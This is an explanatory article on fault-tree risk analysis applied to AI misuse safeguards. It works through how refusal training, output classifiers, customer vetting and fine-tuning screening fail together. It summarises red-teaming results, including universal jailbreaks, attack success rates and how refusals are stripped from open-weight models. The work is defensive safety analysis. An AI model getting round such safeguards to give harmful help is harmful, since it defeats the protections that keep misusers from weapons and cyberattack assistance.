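# The rare-event approximation in fault trees when AI safeguards are likely to fail

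## What does a fault-tree calculation assume when it treats failures as rare?

Fault tree analysis calculates how likely an accident is from the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to it. Engineers use it in the nuclear, aerospace and car industries, among others. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, identifies its possible direct causes, then the possible causes of each of those, and stops at failures simple enough to have their own probabilities. The analyst then calculates from the bottom of the resulting diagram, called the fault tree, to the top.

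The usual fault-tree calculation is an approximation that works when every failure in the tree is improbable, as the failure of a well-maintained valve is. Safeguards on AI systems may fail far more often. A company can train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training may fail nearly every time against someone who keeps rephrasing the request. Anyone who wants to apply the nuclear industry's calculation to AI misuse needs to know which step is approximate and what that step requires.

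### The parts of a fault tree

A basic event is a single failure at the bottom of the tree that the analyst does not break down further. Its probability is written q. The top event is the harm that the tree explains. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) defines the gates as follows. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs.

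For two independent events with probabilities A and B, an AND gate gives A × B and an OR gate gives A + B − A × B. The OR formula subtracts A × B because A + B double-counts the cases in which both events happen. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manual, illustrates the double count with a die. The chance of throwing a 2 is 1/6 and the chance of throwing an even number is 1/2. These add up to 2/3, but the chance of throwing a 2 or an even number is only 1/2, because 2 is even.

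Analysts usually rewrite a large tree as a list of cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event leaves a combination that no longer does. The top event occurs whenever all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, give the example of a system that protects a pipeline against high pressure. It has three pressure transmitters, of which two must work, one logic solver, and two shutdown valves, of which one must close. Its minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs of transmitter failures, the failure of the logic solver alone, and the failure of both valves.

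The method usually comes with two further assumptions. The first is that the fault tree is coherent, meaning that an additional failure can never make the top event less likely. A tree for AI misuse would not be coherent if, for example, a failed data check let in training examples so bad that the model became useless to the misuser as well. The second is a similar drawing rule, which Vesely and colleagues call "No Miracles". If a component would let the accident proceed by working normally, the analyst assumes that it works and does not count on a breakdown to stop the accident.

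The other assumption is that basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. Independence allows the probabilities in an AND gate to be multiplied. The assumption can fail in ordinary hardware. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, an overheating resistor may change the chance that a nearby transistor fails. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of fault trees because real events do not always satisfy it. It is doubtful for safeguards that face the same attacker. Even when basic events are independent, cut sets often are not, because two cut sets that share a basic event tend to occur together. Lundteigen and Rausand treat this as the normal situation.

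### Four safeguards and three routes to harm

In this example, a company sells access to a language model, and a misuser wants harmful help from it. The top event is that the misuser gets that help, and the basic events are the failures of the company's four safeguards. Each probability is for a campaign, meaning all the attempts that one misuser makes toward one goal. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

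| Safeguard | What it does | Failure probability (invented) | The same, divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| C, output classifier | Checks the model's answers and blocks harmful ones | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| V, customer vetting | Keeps untrustworthy customers off an access tier that has no classifier | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| F, screening of fine-tuning data | Rejects harmful examples that customers submit for further training of the model | 0.8 | 0.008 |

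On the ordinary product, a misuser has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier, so R and C must fail. Some customers have access to a tier without the classifier, where a misuser has to pass the vetting and then overcome the refusals, so R and V must fail. The last route is fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples. If the screening misses harmful examples, the training can remove the refusals and leave only the classifier, so F and C must fail. The company does not offer fine-tuning on the tier without the classifier, so failures of F and V alone do not produce the harm.

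This coherent fault tree has an OR gate at the top, three AND gates below it, and two basic events under each AND gate. Its minimal cut sets are RC, RV and FC, so R and C each appear in two of them.

### Adding up the cut sets

The rare-event approximation takes the sum of the cut-set probabilities as the probability of the top event:

P(top) ≈ P(RC) + P(RV) + P(FC)

In the last column of the table, every safeguard fails in fewer than one campaign in a hundred, which suits the rare-event approximation. RC then has probability 0.009 × 0.005 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, RV has 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, and FC has 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The sum is 1.210 × 10⁻⁴.

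The exact value requires taking out the double counts. Mathematicians call the procedure inclusion-exclusion: add the probabilities of the single cut sets, subtract the probability of each pair occurring together, and add back the probability of all three. RC and RV occur together when R, C and V all fail, and RC and FC occur together when R, C and F all fail. For RV and FC to occur together all four safeguards must fail, which is also the condition for all three cut sets to occur, so those two terms cancel. What remains is

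P(top) = P(RC) + P(RV) + P(FC) − P(RCV) − P(RCF)

The two corrections are 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the exact value is 1.2046 × 10⁻⁴, so the sum is too high by about 0.45%. The error is small because an overlap requires a third failure in addition to the two that make up a cut set, and here each third failure multiplies the probability by less than 0.01. With the original probabilities, a third failure is much more likely, and the same sum is 1.21, which is not a valid probability because it exceeds 1.

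Many analysts instead use the min-cut upper bound, which is one minus the product of (1 minus each cut-set probability) and treats the cut sets as independent. For the small probabilities, it gives 1.20995 × 10⁻⁴. This removes less than a hundredth of the plain sum's error, because nearly all of that error comes from the safeguards that the cut sets share. More generally, Collet (1996) found in *Some remarks on rare-event approximation* that the plain sum is accurate if all the basic events have low probabilities, and that the improvement from the upper bound is negligible.

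### Why nuclear analysts adopted the sum

With four safeguards there are only sixteen combinations of failure and success, and a person can check each by hand. *Lessons-learned of using Monte Carlo method with Important Sampling* (Yoo and Heo, 2022) gives the usual size of a nuclear fault tree as roughly 3,000 basic events, which makes 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to list. Inclusion-exclusion over the cut sets is also impractical for large trees, because three cut sets need seven terms and N cut sets need 2^N − 1. By 1981, Vesely and colleagues knew of a tree with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets. Summing the cut-set probabilities takes one multiplication per cut set and one long addition, and the analyst can stop adding once the remaining terms are negligible.

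The rare-event approximation was reasonable for this hardware because failures were uncommon. In the representative figures given by Vesely and colleagues, a pump fails to start about once in a thousand demands, and an emergency diesel generator about three times in a hundred. If a cut set needs two independent pumps to fail, its probability is about one in a million, and the chance that a second such cut set occurs at the same time is far smaller.

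The input data were also rough. Analysts often knew a failure rate only to the nearest power of ten, and Vesely and colleagues remark that nobody believes in extreme precision in a fault-tree evaluation. An error of a few percent is negligible compared with uncertainty that large. The error comes from leaving out the overlaps, which can only make the top event look more likely than it is, and a safety regulator will usually prefer that to an underestimate.

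The method spread along with the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which grew out of a course that its writers had taught since 1975 to more than 200 NRC staff and contractors. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), and over the next two decades the NRC manual became the leading technical source on fault trees.

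### Where the limit of 0.1 comes from

In the *Handbook*'s chapter on probability, Vesely and colleagues state that the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of events, is accurate to within about ten percent when each event in the sum has a probability below 0.1. In a fault tree, these events are the cut sets. The chapter on evaluation gives the same accuracy when the top event's probability is below 0.1. The *Handbook* also uses 0.1 as a limit for single components, but for a different approximation, which replaces the exponential formula for a component's failure over time with a straight line. The working rule that each basic event should stay below about 0.1 is therefore adapted from the *Handbook* rather than quoted from it.

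This adaptation is useful because the two conditions for the sum do not rule out likely basic events. Suppose a harm requires one rare event, with probability 0.01, and at least one of ten others, each with probability 0.9. The ten cut sets each have probability 0.009, so they sum to 0.09. But the harm cannot be more likely than the rare event it depends on, so its true probability is at most 0.01. The sum is nine times too high, even though every cut set, the sum and the true value are all below 0.1. A limit on the basic events would rule out the approximation here, because 0.9 exceeds it.

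Even a limit of 0.1 on each basic event's probability is loose when many cut sets share an event. If all eleven events in that example have a probability of 0.1, the sum is 0.1 but the exact value is about 0.065. At 0.01 each, the sum is less than five percent too high. *Can We Trust PSA?* (2010), a critique of the standard calculations in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA, also called probabilistic risk assessment), gives similarly strict advice. It restricts the min-cut upper bound to trees whose basic events all have probabilities below 0.01. The advice applies to the plain sum too, because the sum is never more accurate than that bound in a coherent tree with independent basic events.

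American nuclear analysts also work to a joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), which ANS (2024) reissued in March 2024. In training material for an earlier edition, ASME (2013) explains that the requirements define what an acceptable risk assessment must contain but not how to carry it out. The *Handbook* is the source to use for the number 0.1.

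All four safeguards in the example exceed the limit, with failure probabilities of 0.4 to 0.9. Likely failures now appear in nuclear work too. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2016) write in *MCS BDD*, a paper on the risk-analysis program RiskSpectrum, that the classic cut-set method suits low-probability events and that the number of high-probability events in current models is growing.

### Where else rarity enters

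Nuclear analysts usually combine fault trees with event trees, diagrams that follow an accident from its start and fork at each safeguard, depending on whether it holds or fails. If a safeguard fails with probability q, the path on which it holds, called the success branch, has probability 1 − q. According to Bäckström and colleagues, the default method in RiskSpectrum leaves that probability out of the calculation, which amounts to setting it to one. Other programs have their own methods for handling success branches, which *Can We Trust PSA?* calls "more or less mathematically justified".

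Analysts also rank safeguards, using importance measures, which express how much each basic event matters to the top event. Vesely and colleagues calculate one such measure by adding up the cut sets that contain a component and dividing by the probability of the top event, so any double counting in the sum passes into the ranking. Rarity thus enters a fault-tree study at three points:

- In adding the cut sets, the analyst ignores the cases in which two or more occur together, which is harmless only while such coincidences are much rarer than the cut sets themselves.
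- In setting success branches to one, the analyst makes an error of a tenth of a percent for a valve that fails once in a thousand demands, and a tenfold error for refusal training that holds in one campaign out of ten.
- In reading importance measures, the analyst expects each failure to be improbable at present, so that a measure such as risk achievement worth, which compares the top event's probability after a certain failure with its probability now, has room to tell the safeguards apart.

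## Do AI safeguards really fail with probabilities near one?

The four failure probabilities in the example are illustrative. In published tests, real safeguards have failed anywhere from about once in 200,000 attempts to ten times in ten. The results vary partly because some companies protect their models much better than others, and partly because testers measure different things. Some count single prompts, some count attack methods, and some record how many hours an expert needs to get through. A fault tree for misuse needs a probability per campaign, which few testers report.

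### From one attempt to a campaign

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then holds through all n attempts of a campaign with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one failure in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard fails on each attempt with probability p = 0.01, the probability that it fails at least once in a campaign of 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 0.993. An analyst could therefore enter the same safeguard in a fault tree as a rare failure or a nearly certain one, depending on whether the unit is the attempt or the campaign. The choice of unit matters less for hardware, because a pump that fails to start once in a thousand demands faces only a few demands in an accident, whereas a misuser can make as many attempts on a safeguard as time, money and the company allow.

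By the same formula, p has to stay below about 0.0002 (one failure in roughly 4,700 attempts) to keep the campaign probability below 0.1 over 500 attempts.

### Refusal training

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of prompts in a test set that get a harmful answer. Many of these prompts contain a jailbreak, a strategy for getting answers that the developer trained the model to withhold.

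In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared versions of a model with and without refusal training. They tested both on a random sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people attack a system so that its developer can find the weak points. The version without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and the version with it did so for about 14 percent.

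Most of the prompts failed even on the unprotected model, so they could not show whether the training stops anything. The basic event R is the failure to stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, so the 14 percent of prompts that beat the trained model are better divided by the 16 percent that beat the untrained one. If every prompt that beat the trained model also beat the untrained one, the training failed on 14 out of every 16 prompts that worked without it, or about 0.88. This is close to the invented 0.9 for R, although it is a rate per prompt on a model from early 2025 or before. The probability of failure over a campaign would be higher.

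A prompt can fail on an unprotected model because the jailbreak makes the answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this for two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model scored 74.2 percent on a set of difficult science questions without a jailbreak, and 32.3 and 49 percent under the two attacks. An attacker who gets past the refusals may therefore get worse help than the model could give.

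### Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also added an input classifier, which checks prompts instead of answers. It lowered the success rate from 14 to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. Per prompt, the output classifier thus let through about a quarter of what the other safeguards had missed.

Anthropic's later tests use a different unit. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a strategy answered more than five of the eight at no less than half the score of an unprotected model. Dividing by the number of queries that the red-teamers had sent gave these rates:

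| Classifier system | Model protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
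| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

At the production version's rate, a campaign of 500 queries would find a vulnerability with probability 0.0025. For the weakest system in the table, the probability is still just 0.009. Taken at face value, these failures are rare by the standards of nuclear risk analysis, and they are the best evidence that the rare-event approximation can apply to an AI safeguard.

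The counts are small, however. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have yielded 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The production version may well be the strongest of the four, but one vulnerability is too little evidence to show that.

The rate also reflects how often red-teamers discover a vulnerability, which can be reused once found. The one vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Whoever found it would have a better than one in 198,000 chance of success on the next query. A misuser with only one question also doesn't need a strategy that answers six of eight, so the rate for getting a single harmful answer should be higher.

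The attackers' skill also matters. All the counts come from participants in Anthropic's red-teaming program. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks (strategies that work on most requests in a field) for the third system in the table, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

In the same paper, the production version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. That rate mostly measures inconvenience to customers and can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests the system missed.

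### Complete systems under expert attack

Government testers tend to attack the whole product, with refusal training, classifiers and any other safeguards switched on, so their results correspond more to a whole cut set, such as RC in the example, than to a single basic event.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of such tests. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and the answers they got were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The effort required did change. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system on requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

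Every system in those tests failed if a campaign means an expert working for up to a week, but only the earlier of the two systems failed if the expert has just 15 minutes.

How easily a safeguard fails depends about as much on the subject of the request as on the system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes one model that took his team about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. The institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. An analyst therefore cannot apply a failure probability for biological misuse to cybercrime, or one company's failure probability to another company.

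*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper kind of test, run for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026. The researchers built attack variants from a fixed set of techniques, most of them publicly known. They combined techniques at random for 1,000 variants and with expert guidance for 500. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five fields, four related to weapons and one to cyberattacks.

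| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

An expert-guided variant worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro with probability 0.46. If variants were independent, at least one of five would succeed with probability 0.95, and against Grok 4.5 two would be enough for about the same probability. The safeguards would then fail with probability near one after very little effort. One exception is biology, where the expert-guided variants produced no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, although they produced ten for the older Grok 4.3.

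The zeros are harder to interpret, because even if the true success rate were 0.3 percent per random variant, a test of 1,000 variants would find nothing about one time in twenty. At that rate, a campaign of 500 variants would succeed with probability 0.78. So the random search alone cannot show that a campaign against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fail.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but experts at the UK institute developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent cites OpenAI's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes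 with a model. Penligent reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI repaired the specific ones it was shown.

The two sets of results are compatible because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, while the institute's experts were free to adapt. A low rate from a fixed list of attacks is evidence about misusers who work from such a list.

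### Models with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer's classifiers and account checks then no longer apply, and tests of the model without them measure only its refusal training.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models in the comparison. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12 percent for the US ones.

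Open-weight models do not always have weak refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model, released in June 2026. The testers gave it 30 computer security requests with a clearly malicious purpose, first unmodified and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The testers also gave it ten tasks that required building working exploits for known software flaws but had no overtly malicious purpose. It refused none of these, over as many as 300 steps per task. How often its refusal training failed thus depended on whether the request looked malicious.

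Even the good result only measures how far a misuser can get with prompts. CAISI calls its findings a lower bound, because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. The UK AI Security Institute adds that removing refusals is cheap and that the same people can also disable any classifier. The developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, its study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that a bypass shared for such a model keeps working indefinitely. For a misuser with some technical skill and an open-weight model, a fault tree should have R close to 1 and C equal to 1.

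### Vetting, account monitoring and fine-tuning

There is much less evidence for the example's other two failure probabilities, 0.4 for customer vetting and 0.8 for screening fine-tuning data, than for the 0.9 for refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute mentions that companies may try to detect and ban malicious users, and warns that access to fine-tuning may create vulnerabilities that are difficult to mitigate, but it gives no rate for either.

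Such rates are hard to obtain. A company can count the accounts it bans, but not the misusers it never noticed. A realistic test would need people to pose as customers, probably for weeks, without the monitoring team knowing.

Account monitoring is hard to treat as another independent barrier, because much of its value comes from limiting the number of attempts. If a company bans a misuser after 20 attempts, a safeguard that fails once in a hundred attempts has a 0.18 probability of failing at least once during the campaign, compared with 0.993 over 500 attempts. A misuser who can open 25 accounts can still make 500 attempts. An analyst could represent monitoring in a fault tree by changing n, the number of attempts, in the calculation for the other safeguards, instead of adding a basic event.

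The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a draft industry standard for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors would grade ease of discovery and ease of deployment from 0 to 3. These grades may help engineers decide what to fix first, but they are not failure probabilities, so engineers cannot multiply them in a fault tree.

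### When two safeguards must fail together

Converting failure probabilities per attempt into probabilities per campaign becomes error-prone when an attack has to get past more than one safeguard. An example is a campaign of 500 attempts against two independent safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 per attempt.

If a single attempt has to beat both at once, it succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The campaign probability is then

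1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.049

An analyst might instead convert each safeguard separately, which gives 0.993 for both, and multiply the results:

0.993 × 0.993 ≈ 0.987

The second answer is twenty times the first. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the probability that each safeguard fails at some point in the campaign, perhaps one on Monday and the other on Thursday. Failures on different days are enough for the misuser only if getting past one safeguard on Monday still counts on Thursday.

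Some safeguards need to be defeated only once. A customer who has passed the vetting stays on the access tier and can keep trying to get past the model's refusals for as long as the account lasts. Harmful fine-tuning data that slips through the screening changes the model for every later conversation. Multiplying campaign probabilities is therefore reasonable for the cut sets RV and FC. The 0.987 figure assumes 500 attempts at each safeguard. If the misuser has 500 attempts in total and works on one safeguard after the other, the probability is 0.960, which is still far above 0.049.

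The right figure for RC is less clear, because refusal training and the output classifier both act on the same answer. If the misuser starts from scratch on every attempt, both safeguards have to fail on the same attempt, and 0.049 is the right kind of figure. If a method that works against one safeguard keeps working while the misuser looks for a way past the other, the right figure is closer to 0.987. The universal jailbreaks in the tests above are reusable in this way, which supports the higher figure, at least for skilled attackers.

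The choice makes a large difference to the example. Multiplying the campaign probabilities of R and C gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. But if a campaign has 100 independent attempts and both safeguards must fail on the same one, the campaign probabilities correspond to about 0.023 and 0.0069 per attempt, and the probability of RC falls to 0.016. The figure of 0.45 is correct only if the failure of R means that the misuser finds a reusable way past the refusals at some point in the campaign, and the failure of C means the same for the classifier. The example uses the terms in this sense.

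### Why attempts are not independent

The conversion formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that one misuser in a hundred has a method that always works, and the other ninety-nine have no method that works. The average failure rate is still 0.01 per attempt, but the probability that a randomly chosen misuser succeeds at least once stays at 0.01 even after 500 attempts. A measured rate of 0.01 per attempt is therefore compatible with a 500-attempt campaign having a success probability of 0.01, 0.993, or anything in between.

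Attempts in a real campaign are not independent, and the chance of success can fall or rise as the campaign continues. One person's attempts resemble each other, so after fifty failures the next is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. Persistent attackers also learn, which raises their chance of success, while the company may fix the weakness or close the account. In the UK institute's seven-hour test, the expert made no progress for hours and then had a method that worked reliably, which does not look like a series of attempts with equal chances of success.

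This makes it risky to extrapolate even from a test that reports its number of attempts. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would be 6.7 percent per attempt and 99.9 percent over 100 attempts, but neither number was measured. The report's statement also follows one about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it may not apply to a customer who asks for harmful help directly.

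### Test prompts and real misusers

An attack success rate can depend heavily on which prompts the tester chose. For its malicious cyber requests, CAISI used the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, which raises the rate. Sharma and colleagues sampled from everything their red-teamers had tried, including the failures, which lowers it. Neither rate measures what fraction of the people who want harmful help would get it.

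Testers also count an answer as a success when the model complies. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. If the top event is that the misuser obtains help that works, the compliance rate will probably overstate its probability.

To get from attempts to real misusers, an analyst needs to know how persistent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine misusers in ten give up after 5 attempts and one in ten makes 500, and that each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.01. The first group succeeds with probability 0.049 and the second with 0.993, so a randomly chosen misuser succeeds with probability

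0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 0.993 ≈ 0.14

The right entry is 0.993 if the tree covers only determined misusers and 0.14 if it covers everyone who tries. Both are above the limit of 0.1. For everyone who tries, putting the average number of attempts, 54.5, into the conversion formula would give 0.42, three times the right value, because most of the attempts come from a few people who need only one success each.

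## How far does the sum of cut-set probabilities overshoot?

With the original failure probabilities, the cut sets in the example have probabilities of 0.45 (RC), 0.36 (RV) and 0.40 (FC). They add up to 1.21, but the exact probability of the top event is 0.67. The sum is 81 percent too high, compared with 0.45 percent when every failure is a hundred times rarer.

### Subtracting the overlaps

Inclusion-exclusion removes the double counts. RC and RV occur together with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, RC and FC with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and RV and FC with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.144. Subtracting these three overlaps from 1.21 leaves 0.526.

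That is too low, because of the campaigns in which all three cut sets occur. The sum counts them three times and the subtraction removes them three times, once for each pair, so they have dropped out altogether. Adding them back gives the exact value:

P(top) = 1.21 − (0.18 + 0.36 + 0.144) + 0.144 = 0.67

Stopping after the sum gives an upper bound on the probability, and stopping after subtracting the pairs gives a lower bound. With more cut sets, the results keep alternating. *An Investigation and Implementation of Quantification Methods for Probabilistic Contingency Analysis* (Yue, Larangeira and colleagues, 2020), a study of failures in electricity grids, gives the first two results as the upper and lower bounds.

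The lower bound can be very close to the exact value when failures are moderately rare. PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, from the manual of a commercial reliability program, works through a fault tree for an overheating motor whose cut sets have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. The sum is 0.21, subtracting the pairs gives a lower bound of 0.184, and the exact value is 0.1855. In the four-safeguard example, the same two steps only place the answer between 0.526 and 1.21.

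When failures are likely and there are many cut sets, further steps can make the result worse before they make it better. Suppose a company has ten products that all rely on the same refusal training, which fails with probability 0.9. Each product also has its own second safeguard, which fails with probability 0.5, and a misuser can try all ten products. The exact probability of harm is 0.899. The sum is 4.5, subtracting the pairs gives −5.6, and adding back the triples gives 7.9. The result first falls between 0 and 1 after the sixth step, when it is 0.20. After the eighth step it is within 2 percent of the exact value, but by then the analyst has calculated 1,012 of the 1,023 terms.

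### What the sum measures

The figure of 1.21 is a correct answer to a different question. It is exactly the expected number of cut sets that occur in a campaign. Out of 1,000 campaigns in the example, the average numbers are as follows:

| Cut sets that occur in the campaign | Campaigns | Cut sets in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 0 |
| One | 274 | 274 |
| Two | 252 | 504 |
| Three | 144 | 432 |
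| All campaigns | 1,000 | 1,210 |

The misuser succeeds in 670 campaigns, and cut sets occur 1,210 times in them. A successful campaign therefore has 1.81 cut sets on average, which is also the ratio of the sum to the exact probability. In any fault tree, the sum is too high by a factor equal to the average number of cut sets that occur when the top event does. The rare-event approximation in effect assumes that this average is 1. For the probabilities divided by 100, the average is 1.0045.

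The sum of cut-set probabilities is the expected number of cut sets that occur, so it can exceed one even though a probability can't. PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, another page of the manual, warns that this can happen when cut sets are likely. The sum is never too low, because at least one cut set has occurred whenever the top event occurs, which makes the expected number at least as large as the top event's probability. This holds even if the cut sets are not independent, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events counted are related, but it does require the probability of each cut set to be right.

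The expected number, 1.21, is useful to a company that wants to know how many separate routes it will have to close after an average campaign. The chance that a misuser gets harmful help is 0.67.

### The min-cut upper bound

The min-cut upper bound starts from the probability that no harm occurs. The top event fails to occur only if none of the cut sets occurs. If the cut sets were independent, an analyst could multiply the probabilities that each does not occur:

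P(no cut set occurs) ≈ (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.55 × 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.211

The bound is one minus this product, or 0.789. It can't exceed one, however many cut sets there are. *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms* (Zvoncek and Nusbaumer, 2018) traces the bound to J. D. Esary and F. Proschan, who published it in a Boeing research report in February 1962. Many programs and papers still call it the Esary-Proschan method.

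The true probability that no cut set occurs is 0.33, well above 0.211. The probability that RC does not occur is 0.55. If RC does not occur, R is more likely to have held, so the probability that RV does not occur rises from 0.64 to 0.67. If neither occurs, the probability that C held rises from 0.5 to 0.86. FC can't occur unless C fails, so the probability that FC does not occur rises from 0.60 to 0.89. The product 0.55 × 0.67 × 0.89 is 0.33.

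In any coherent fault tree with independent basic events, the absence of one cut set either makes the absence of the others more likely or leaves it unchanged. The simple product is therefore never above the true probability of no harm, so the bound is never below the true probability of harm. Yue and colleagues state that the bound equals the true probability of harm only if the basic events are independent and none appears in more than one cut set.

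The size of the error depends on which events the cut sets share. Multiplying out the formula for the bound gives an expression like inclusion-exclusion, except that each overlap is a simple product of cut-set probabilities:

| Cut sets that occur together | True overlap | Overlap in the min-cut bound | Shared safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC and RV | 0.18 | 0.162 | R |
| RC and FC | 0.36 | 0.18 | C |
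| RV and FC | 0.144 | 0.144 | none |
| All three | 0.144 | 0.065 | R and C |

For RC and FC, the bound multiplies by C's failure probability twice, although C has to fail only once, so the calculated overlap is half the true one. For RC and RV, it multiplies by R's failure probability twice, which matters much less because that probability, 0.9, is close to one. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) explain more generally, in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities*, that if a shared event has occurred, the other cut sets that contain it become more likely, so the overlap is larger than the product of the cut sets' probabilities.

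The small errors accumulate when many cut sets share one event. With different numbers of the products described above, all relying on the same refusal training, the results are:

| Products | Sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.698 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.909 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.997 | 0.899 |

The true probability of harm cannot exceed 0.9, because no product produces the harm unless the refusal training fails. The bound is already above 0.9 with four products, and it approaches one as the company adds more. With ten products, the bound is only 11 percent higher than the true probability of harm, but it implies a 0.0025 chance that the misuser gets nothing, when the true chance is 0.10.

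An analyst can remove this error by taking the common event out first. PTC's *Esary Proschan* describes a version of the method in which the program multiplies the probability of the events common to all cut sets by a bound calculated from what remains. For four products that gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.844, which is exact. In the four-safeguard example no safeguard appears in all three cut sets, so this version changes nothing, but grouping cut sets by hand still helps. If the analyst treats RC and FC as one route, in which C fails along with at least one of R and F, that route has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Combining it with RV by the usual formula gives 0.674, very close to 0.67.

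Zvoncek and Nusbaumer test a tree with five cut sets (one single event and four pairs), in which each basic event has probability 0.2. They report that the bound equals the exact value of 0.3037, but the formula gives 0.3205 for the cut sets they list. Their program may have simplified the tree by grouping events before calculating, so its output is weak evidence for the accuracy of the plain formula.

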